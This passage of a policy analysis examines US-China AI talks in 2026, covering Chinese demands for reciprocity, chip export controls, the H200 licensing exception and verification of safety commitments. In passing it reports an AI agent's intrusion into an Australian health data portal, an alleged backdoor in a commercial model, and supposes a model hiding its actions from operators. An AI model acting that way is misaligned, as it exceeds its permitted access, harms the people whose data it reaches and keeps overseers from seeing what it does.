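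Zeng Yi's reasons do not depend on which country is ahead. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he told Senator Sanders's panel that there was no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough", which would apply equally to Chinese and American systems. Xue Lan told the same panel that bilateral and regional agreements on AI were too fragmented to work as well as they should. In a July interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present. He concluded that this made China's leadership more important, so he did not treat American cooperation as a condition.

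Zeng's and Xue's remarks to the panel appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, and it left out the speakers' grievances. It quotes a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and urged that humans keep the ability to press the stop button. Sihao Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that Zhang also accused "a certain developed country" in the same speech of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. American readers can see China as a partner or an adversary depending on which parts of the speech are quoted.

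| Demand | Who makes it | Stage at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Xi, Guo Jiakun, commerce ministry | None stated; describes the whole relationship |
| An end to curbs on chips and cloud computing | Commerce ministry, *People's Daily* | None stated |
| No new restrictions just before a round | Xiao Qian | Talking productively |
| Safe venues and a less hostile narrative | Xiao Qian | Talking productively |
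| Mutual trust | Li Yan | Deeper cooperation |
| Red lines that both sides accept | Sun Chenghao | Signing |
| Matching duties; no framework defined by America alone | Cai Cuihong | Signing |
| The UN as main channel, with a say for developing countries | Guo Jiakun, *People's Daily* | Global rules |

None of these speakers sets a condition for complying, such as saying that China would stop reporting incidents if Washington imposed new chip controls. One reason may be that there is almost nothing to comply with yet. But an American negotiator would want to know whether China's compliance had conditions, because a promise that lapses whenever relations worsen is of little use in a crisis.

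### A forum for every country

The demand for an inclusive forum is older than the dialogue. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a summit for his Belt and Road infrastructure programme, two weeks before the Bletchley meeting. In it, Huang reports, China asserted that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI, a claim Wu Zhaohui repeated at Bletchley. The Initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern the technology. It also condemned "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", terms Chinese diplomats use for chip controls and sanctions. It included safety proposals that British or American officials might also have made, such as testing systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control.

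Huang, a doctoral student at Oxford when he wrote, saw two motives behind the demand. China was courting developing countries, and it was gathering opposition to the chip controls while it was falling behind on the most advanced systems. The UN suits both purposes because developing countries carry more weight there than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. But Huang also took the demand seriously, because he thought developing countries needed a voice and that it would be a mistake to leave them only forums in which China had undue influence.

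China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries founded it in July 2026. Most of them are in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Just before the launch, the *People's Daily* made the case for such a body in an article under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026). It argued that rules dominated by a handful of countries could not govern a technology that crosses every border, and that every country should have the right to take part equally in writing them. It also said that high-income countries own most of the world's top supercomputers, that Africa has less than 1 per cent of data-centre capacity, and that "certain countries" were using governance to protect their competitive advantage.

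Xiao reports that some in Washington suspected the new organisation was a rival bloc, China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the supply chains behind chips and AI. Xue calls the idea that it might replace the UN a "complete misconception". He says the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, so a country that ignores its decisions faces moral condemnation, while the new organisation turns ideas into action. He also expects Chinese companies to gain business from it by deploying AI systems and building infrastructure abroad. Smaller members have an equal right to take part, but some will depend on Chinese models. Huang Ping warns that countries reliant on American technology may have to follow American rules, so by the same reasoning these members may have to follow Chinese rules.

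Equality for all states is in tension with a dialogue between two powers. Guo supported both, calling the bilateral talks "an important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. Sun says that Chinese-American cooperation reflects the responsibilities that come with the two countries' capabilities, and is not meant to create a "G2", or joint rule by two powers. His argument is based on strength, like CICIR's claim that only these two countries could bring about effective governance, whereas China had said in the Initiative that a country's strength should make no difference to its rights.

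Whether the two fit depends on what the dialogue produces. A channel for reporting incidents or a promise about nuclear launches binds only the two governments. Other countries lose nothing by being absent from those talks, and they benefit if a war becomes less likely. Shared tests for new models or a common scale of risk would in practice apply everywhere, because people all over the world use American and Chinese models. The journalist who interviewed Xue had met an Ethiopian delegate at the Shanghai conference who valued Chinese AI because it could handle Amharic, which has over 100 million users. Ethiopia has a stake in how such a model is tested but no seat in the bilateral talks.

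Sun's plan for nuclear command could create the problem even with good intentions. Beijing and Washington would agree on a principle, persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then take it to the UN. That order is practical, but every other country would receive a text that two powers had already settled, which is close to what Cai says China will not accept from the United States.

If China made the UN a precondition, the bilateral talks would probably end. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Beijing still says it prefers the UN, but it has kept meeting the Americans without it.

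### Demands and conduct

China has often joined talks and agreements that its complaints suggested it would refuse. It attended the Bletchley summit, which was held outside the UN, two weeks after announcing an Initiative that favoured the UN. In Geneva its diplomats protested against the chip controls but continued the talks. In Lima Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons with Biden, whose chip controls his government had denounced, and in May 2026 he agreed to a new dialogue while controls were still in force.

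Relations were also bad in the months before the New York round. Over the summer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an openly downloadable model that shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American ones. Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, and Bessent floated sanctions against them. According to Xiao, China's commerce ministry replied with talk of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. He Lifeng and Bessent still held their talks on 20 September. But Bessent had only threatened sanctions, so the episode was not a full test of Xiao's request.

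On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued its new rule on remote access to chips. The rule required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and took effect on the day the presidents met. When reporters asked Trump that Monday about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". His remark roughly matches Xiao's advice, which the Commerce Department had just gone against.

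Beijing objected, and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. Xi still met Trump and said the two sides should constructively manage the differences they could not yet resolve. The Chinese readout did not mention chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told reporters that day that the United States needed to take "concrete steps" to undo the harm. He presented this as the next matter to address, not as a reason to have cancelled the summit.

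A summit is an imprecise test of conditions on AI, because the presidents had much else at stake. Their earlier meetings had produced a framework for tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi could have cared a great deal about the chip rule and still decided not to risk the truce over it.

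The AI working session planned for 27 November would help show how firm Xiao's small request about timing is. A new technology restriction came out eleven days before that date. If Beijing postponed the session because of the restriction, her request was firmer than all the sweeping complaints in the *People's Daily*. But no official on either side has said so, and trade negotiators miss dates for many reasons. A December session under the same restriction would suggest that timing matters less than she thinks.

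China's conduct so far shows only that it will talk and sign statements of principle. The Bletchley declaration and the Lima statement required little of China, and the incident channel is still mostly a plan. The chip controls have not stopped China from signing agreements like these, but nobody has yet offered it one that would require much more of it.

Beijing has never set out its conditions in one place, which also makes it hard for outsiders to measure conduct against them. Xiao herself writes that China has consistently called for technical engagement over "politicized discussions", but "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives". As a result, the United States shapes much of the international narrative and many of the proposed agenda items. Five weeks after her article appeared, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new mechanism would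 first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible Chinese department, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026) reports. Yuyuan Tantian's list of topics has since filled part of the gap, but it relies on an unnamed source.

Despite the demand for an equal say over the agenda, Beijing leaves some of that say unused by not publishing an agenda of its own. It may prefer to make its proposals in private, where it can drop them without embarrassment, and its negotiators may well arrive with a full list. But publishing nothing also makes it easy for Americans to claim that all the ideas are theirs.

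### What the demands are for

Some of the demands seem meant for readers at home. Huan Yu Ping's article appeared in Chinese on page 3 of the Party's newspaper, three days before Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference, and praised the policies he was about to present. The questions in Xue's interview repeatedly turned to the Communist Party's foresight. Xiao and Sun, by contrast, have published essays in English that ask for much less. Readers in developing countries matter too, since the complaint that a few states dominate the rules is likely to find more sympathy there than in Washington. But these audiences can't explain all the demands, since the interviews with Li and Zhang, as tough as anything in the Party press, came out in English, and the commerce ministry addresses its protests directly to the American government.

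Another view is that the demands are opening bids, which China will lower in return for something. This fits the commerce ministry best, since it has an obvious interest in chips and nothing to lose by asking for the removal of every restriction. But a bargainer normally says what it would give in return, and none of the official statements between May and early December offered a safety commitment in exchange for looser controls. Xi did not link the two in Shenzhen either, at least in public. China may be making such offers in private, in which case the published demands are a poor guide to what it wants.

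The record best fits the view that the demands determine how much China will agree to, not whether it attends. Xiao comes close to saying this when she makes progress depend on confidence, as does Chen when he proposes starting with non-sensitive subjects. This view would explain why China keeps attending and why the talks have so far produced principles and channels but no limits on anyone's models.

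Those results may also have come about because the Americans did not want more either. Even after agreeing to the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When neither side is pushing for a deep agreement, an outsider cannot tell whose conditions are keeping it shallow. An outsider could tell if Washington offered a binding, reciprocal limit while keeping its chip controls, and Beijing had to accept it or explain its refusal.

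## Chip controls as the price of an agreement

Washington could trade away the chip controls more easily than anything else China complains about. Some commentators want Washington to ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Others want to tighten them for the sake of safety, or to keep the two issues separate.

### What the controls bar

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence and who can have one. In 2023, a year after the first controls, it tightened the rules to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling versions designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. That May, days before the rule took effect, the Trump administration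 announced that it would not enforce it. It replaced the rule in November 2026.

During that gap Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, mainly in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that renting supplies about 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Any estimate of smuggling is rough, but if these figures are nearly right, almost half of China's AI compute came through loopholes in the controls or weak enforcement.

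The rule of 16 November closes the rental route, at least on paper. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. That exemption will be awkward to apply because Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, build advanced AI models alongside their shops and video feeds.

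### The H200 exception

Nvidia's H200 processor is the main exception to the ban on direct sales. According to JD Supra, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and that AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for these chips. It now judges each application on its merits, provided that the chip stays under limits on computing power and memory speed.

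The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order, or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China must not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before the chips leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and several other countries.

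The chips pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. This lets the US government collect its share as a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The tariff uses the same chip performance limits as the licensing rule, and the two were introduced together, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

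In May, Reuters reported that around ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Records that a House committee released on 19 November suggest that the limit varied by company. Alibaba got 75,000 chips, Tencent and its subsidiaries got 150,000, and Baidu got 43,000, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

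No H200s had reached China by the May summit, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing admitted its first deliveries in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

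The sales stopped soon afterwards, when Nvidia said it would no longer sell the H200 in China.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. He said Trump had drawn a "very firm line" at the H200 and that he expected no policy change, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed the following week, and Huang returned to Nvidia eleven days after leaving it. The H200 policy remained in place, so Nvidia could resume sales if it wanted to and Beijing allowed the imports.

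### Who held back

Bessent blamed the halt on a "paucity of orders" from China, which he said was trying to build its own chips. In May, Trump had similarly said that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to". The House records complicate this explanation. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and was allocated 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. An application does not commit a company to buy, but one that asks for nearly a million chips is probably short of them, and the reluctance to buy was mostly the Chinese government's.

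Fudan University researchers writing about the May summit thought the Americans were confusing cause and effect, since American licensing conditions, procedures and security reviews also determined whether a deal went through. The records partly support this, as the bureau had approved only a quarter of the chips requested. But it had approved far more than China received, so by the summer Chinese restrictions were limiting deliveries more than American ones.

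The researchers give two reasons for Beijing's caution. The first is the fear that when chips pass through the United States for testing, someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor that gives an outsider hidden access. The researchers describe this as a potential risk, not something that has happened. The second is that China has its own chip industry to protect, and every H200 that Alibaba buys could mean one fewer sale for Huawei. Chinese companies made more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in the country in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4, one of the leading Chinese models, can run on several kinds of domestic chip.

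They also object to "conditional approval" because Beijing could see the revenue share and the one-sided testing as a way for the United States to keep extracting value from China's computing infrastructure. Accepting these terms would mean recognising Washington's authority to set the rules of the supply chain. They therefore think China is unlikely to treat conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access.

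The licensing rule partly supports this complaint. Washington wrote the terms alone, and they are not reciprocal. The laboratory cannot be under Chinese control, and the US government learns who uses the Chinese buyer's machines, while China has no matching right. The bureau also states that the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's.

The American answer is that a seller may set terms and a buyer may refuse them, as China largely did. Before December 2025, Chinese companies had almost no prospect of a licence for the H200, so conditional access was an improvement. Both points are reasonable for ordinary commerce, but they are less persuasive if Washington wants to offer the same licences in exchange for a safety agreement, because Beijing has already shown that it places little value on H200s sold on these terms.

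### Four views on chips and safety

Many Chinese critics argue that chip controls must ease before the two countries can cooperate seriously on safety. They assume that cooperation needs trust and that the controls show hostile intent. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, since anyone can see whether a sale goes ahead. China has held talks without any easing, so the demand matters mainly for deeper commitments, such as limits on its models.

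Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider directly trading looser chip controls for a safety pact. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from creating powerful AI. If the controls achieve little, the United States gives up little by relaxing them. But the less the controls hurt China, the less it is likely to concede for their removal. The proposal works best if the controls slow China enough that it wants them removed, but not enough to protect American security.

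McGuire wants to tighten chip controls because he thinks a larger American lead would make an agreement possible. In his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and so uses safety talks to seek technology. He thinks closing the loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. China would then feel threatened by American models and see even modest limits on them as worth having. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American systems would catch it cheating.

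It is doubtful that feeling threatened would lead China to make a deal. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied possible topics for the AI talks, observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating controls while it is behind. He considers this the better parallel for AI. McGuire replies that Washington's alternatives are worse. It could let China catch up and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI disaster to spur diplomacy, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons.

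Anthropic made a related case in its paper "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", published on 14 May while Trump was in Beijing. It argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models, but that Chinese laboratories could cut the American lead to a few months through loopholes in the controls, computing power overseas and distillation. A close race, it said, would make governments and companies less careful, since both might put off safety rules "for fear of falling behind". Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that tighter controls would slow, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't refute it.

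The fear of falling behind is also a problem for Anthropic's own conclusion. A country that is behind should feel that fear most, so controls that widen the gap might make American companies more careful and Chinese companies less careful. The paper's case is strongest if the worst dangers arrive with the leading models, because then the leader's care matters most.

Other Americans want to keep chips and safety apart. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable, and thinks the two sides can manage without one because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder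 Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer recommends narrow talks on how to test models, with limits on what either side discloses. Kimmel agrees that export controls belong in the economic channels where the governments already discuss them. Since September, however, the governments have held the AI talks in those same channels.

McGuire and Singer both want chips off the agenda, but they disagree about what should happen outside the talks. McGuire would tighten the controls while the talks continue. Triolo's objection to Anthropic's position applies to this combination. He complains that Anthropic never explains why deeper cooperation on safety could survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial".

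American policy in November was close to McGuire's advice. Bessent, who leads the safety talks, had spent months pushing for the rule on remote access, and he got it hours before leaving for Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Daniel Remler of CNAS read this as a signal that Bessent takes AI risks seriously but won't relax chip controls for the sake of the talks. Triolo's objection remains unresolved, because Xi still met Trump but the AI working session may have been delayed.

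### What each side would be buying

If the United States trades chips for safety commitments, it could deliver the chips without getting the safety measures it was promised. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, Washington can't take it back or undo any model training done on it. But Beijing could drop a promise to test models before release at any time, or leave it formally in place while companies ignored it.

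China faces a different risk, because Washington can withdraw a licence, and Nvidia stopped even the shipments that Washington had approved. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the November rule hasty and attributed it to domestic pressure and struggles between departments. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, likewise thought the controversy over Huang had driven it. A Chinese negotiator could fairly doubt an American promise of chips if a scandal at one company can change the policy, especially since China could not take back what it had disclosed about its models.

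The two governments could reduce both risks by making the exchange in small steps, with the United States approving a batch of chips after China carries out each safety measure. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and China would have to keep buying to benefit from a deal, so Washington could always withhold the next batch.

Rented computing power would be an even safer concession for the United States, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Some Southeast Asian operators wrote this right into their contracts with Chinese companies in case American rules changed. But the November rule has just closed most of that route, and the risk of being cut off makes renting unattractive to Beijing. The Fudan researchers say China will not build critical infrastructure on supplies that it considers unstable or uncontrollable. A model trained on rented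 chips would also remain usable after the lease ended.

China could fairly easily check whether the United States was keeping its half of the bargain. It could count the chips, and after its experience with the H200 it would be wise to count deliveries rather than approvals. It could also examine the chips for backdoors, although proving that a complex chip has none is much harder than finding one.

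The United States would first have to check that the chips stayed with the approved buyers. It had only eight export-control officers abroad last year and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025 one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to inspect a company's servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least US$510 million worth of servers to China and showed him dummies fitted with stickers from the real machines.

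Software could help, since Nvidia has built a feature that can show which country a chip is in. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass in December, would require a check of this kind, though Nvidia has opposed the idea. A Chinese buyer who already worries about backdoors is unlikely to welcome a chip that reports its location to the other side, so the American check would make the Chinese one more important.

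Safety promises are the hardest to check. McGuire thinks any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify. Kimmel cites the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking as a warning, because it banned theft done with the "intent" of helping companies, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to publish test results before releasing a model would avoid that problem, since outsiders could see whether a report had appeared, but it would reveal nothing about models that a company kept for its own use.

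### Whether relief is still worth much

China's chip industry lowers the value of an American offer, but analysts disagree about how much. The Fudan researchers' figure of 41 per cent is the domestic industry's share of chips sold in China. McGuire instead compares China's output with the far larger American total, and writes that China will produce only about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of American firms this year. The two figures can both be right, because China could supply much of its own market and still be desperately short of compute.

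If Washington enforces the November rule, relief from chip controls will be worth more to China, because the rule threatens about a quarter of its supply. Researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, and Mint expects it to widen. Bessent thinks China is "many years behind" in making chips. If he is right, relief will stay valuable for some time, although permission to buy the ageing H200 will lose its value sooner. A serious offer would need to include newer processors such as Nvidia's B30A, which Washington had not approved for sale to China as of May.

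If Chinese chips improve quickly, the United States should offer to relax its chip controls soon, while China still values the concession. If the need for compute grows faster than Chinese factories can meet it, as McGuire expects, the concession becomes more valuable and Washington can wait.

### Has Beijing named a price?

China has not publicly offered a safety measure in exchange for looser chip controls, and American accounts of the Geneva talks do not describe such an offer. Singer writes only that the Chinese side there was "motivated to lift export controls".

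Official protests in 2026 were about trade and technology. In June the commerce ministry asked Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After the November rule, Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue.

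American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation with China, yet they have traded one before. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Each side could restore its restriction within days and see at once whether the other had kept its word. A swap of chips for safety commitments could not be reversed or checked as quickly.

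Beijing may also find it embarrassing to ask for the controls to be lifted. Its commentators insist that they will not stop China's progress in AI. Offering safety measures in exchange for their removal would be at odds with that position, and would undercut China's claim that it already develops AI responsibly. Washington would find it just as awkward to bargain away controls that it justifies as essential to national security.

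## Reciprocal duties: who writes the tests and who is inspected

Even if the bargain excluded chips, the two governments would have to settle who defines a dangerous model, who tests for one, and whose engineers may inspect whose machines. Two Chinese scholars who have written about this in some detail agree on what China should keep to itself.

### Cai's three principles

In *Shared safety responsibility*, an essay in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, Cai (2026) says that guardrails on AI should rest on reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Under reciprocity, one side must not write the standards while the other submits to inspection. Washington and Beijing can compare how they classify risks, report incidents, evaluate models and run red-teaming exercises. China could support test formats that work in both countries, shared terms for risk, and exchanges about testing methods.

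She also says China could not accept one country's own test results becoming the international standard, or safety evaluation becoming "a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". The weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, so they are the most valuable thing owned by a company that keeps its models private.

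Cai lists model-evaluation systems and standards bodies among the fields where the United States is ahead, and thinks it is turning that lead into power over the rules. Her worry has a practical basis, because if two delegations pool their tests, the one that brings more will supply most of the common set, even if nobody intends it. *China Daily* made a harsher complaint in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for moderating frontier development. The newspaper compared their proposal to a club whose rules were drafted "before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese laboratories can partly remedy the imbalance by bringing their own tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already has some.

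Cai's boundaries are limits on the subject matter. The two countries can discuss cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines in nuclear command, but they should not treat all civilian AI as a security problem. She includes cloud services in this warning, and six months later the American rule on remote access to chips restricted those services.

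Openness means that other countries take part. She gives roles to the United Nations, its telecommunications agency and the International Organization for Standardization, and also to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China but not the United States. If either of those two groups wrote a safety standard, it would do so without the United States as a member, a position she refuses to accept for China.

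### Liu Chong's common language

Liu Chong, who directs the centre for science, technology and strategy at the think tank CICIR, wants China and the United States to begin with a "common language" for AI risk that governments, companies and researchers can all use. He says the two countries need not adopt the same industrial policies or share core technology and model parameters. The press reported his proposal on 30 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, and the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) summarised it from the *South China Morning Post*.

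His examples show that, to share a vocabulary, the two sides would have to agree on how far a model can act on its own before its autonomy counts as dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when a company should slow or stop training as the risk grows.

Liu doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and unsafe while the technology changes so fast. He therefore prefers adjusting the response as the risk changes over setting abstract red lines. A model that began to hide its actions from its operators might move to a higher risk level and trigger more testing, and a worse finding might trigger a pause. A fixed line, such as a ban on models above a certain size, goes out of date when smaller models can do the same things.

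A graded system would rely on each government's judgement of its own companies, whereas outsiders can often tell whether a country has crossed a fixed line. A government that feared falling behind would have an incentive to grade leniently. Liu's order of steps partly addresses this, because two governments that have already agreed what each grade means can at least use the same definitions when they dispute one.

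Many Americans would accept his starting point. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written for the September round, also recommends sharing research and agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns. Under the Brookings proposal, the two sides would regularly exchange information and plans without trading concessions, and would leave red lines and release restrictions until a minimum of trust returns.

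Liu disagrees with the Americans over who should disclose first. He argues that American companies should lead in publishing information about risk, because most of the best American models are closed to outsiders, which makes other countries anxious. He also wants stricter supervision of frontier companies, so that a few leading companies do not decide the direction of AI governance.

Yuyuan Tantian had made a harsher version of this demand a month earlier. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that, in a post on 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that "substantive" talks should wait until Washington had shown that American AI companies must meet the same requirements on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wrote that all participants must jointly draw the line between real security threats and mere technological competition. No other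 commentator close to the government came as near to setting a precondition for talks. He Lifeng met Bessent three weeks later, though Beijing could still say that the New York round was not substantive.

Putting American companies first departs from strict reciprocity, but it is not unreasonable, because the companies with the most capable models know most about how such models fail. American companies have also begun to disclose incidents without any agreement. On 5 October, CCTV's current affairs programme *World Weekly* (世界周刊) reported to Chinese viewers that OpenAI had apologised for its agent's intrusion into the Australian health data portal. An American negotiator could ask what China would publish in return, which Liu's proposal, as reported, does not specify.

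### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Even with goodwill, a state has to let its rival inspect it to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and the rival may then see things that make the state easier to attack or overtake. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) call the need for monitoring the main impediment to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but "not so much as to threaten its security".

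In its simplest form, this gives a condition for a deal to be possible. Let *c* be the least openness that would convince the rival that it would notice cheating, and *s* the most openness the state can allow before the harm from what the rival learns outweighs the benefit of the agreement. A deal is possible only if *c* is no greater than *s*. Otherwise, enough openness to convince the rival would be too much for the state, and the two may continue an arms race that both would prefer to stop.

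The article's main model allows only one side to arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to let both sides arm and report that the main results hold. Each state then monitors the other and is monitored itself, so there are two conditions to meet, and demanding identical openness can make both harder to satisfy.

Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 10 the United States needs to see 5 of China's AI programme, and China can tolerate showing 6. China needs to see only 2 of the American programme, and the United States can tolerate showing 3. If each side can open by a different amount, a deal is possible, for example with China at 5 and the United States at 2. If both must open by the same amount, no deal is possible, because the United States needs to see at least 5 but can tolerate showing at most 3. The figures are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether reciprocity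 means the same kinds of duty or the same amount of exposure. Cai's text requires only that neither side be the other's examiner, which leaves room for some difference in amount.

The gap between *c* and *s* is worse for AI than it was for many weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, a closer look is more likely to reveal unrelated secrets. AI has both problems. Alibaba's data centres may run a shopping site and train an advanced model on the same kinds of chip, so an inspector who wanted to rule out the training would have to learn a good deal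 about the shopping site.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it makes an exception for an agreement against developing superintelligence, which could work even if verification exposed more than the two states would like. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government that believed this would expect very little benefit from going without an agreement and could tolerate more exposure, so in the terms above, *s* rises.

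It is unclear whether Beijing believes that AI could threaten human survival. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers have mostly treated AI as powerful but governable, and that the foreign ministry responded to the American warnings of September by condemning "fearmongering". On 16 November, however, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could lead AI to develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If the journal's view spread among officials, China might accept checks that it now refuses.

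In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman asks why some arms control agreements have intrusive verification while others rely on very little transparency. She argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, caused for example by a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Unequal exposure

The same inspection rule would fall more heavily on the United States than on China. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has added about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022. If inspectors spent the same time on every chip, American data centres would host about seven days of inspection for each day in China. The rule would put far more American buildings under Chinese supervision than the reverse, even though Beijing might suspect it of putting China under American supervision.

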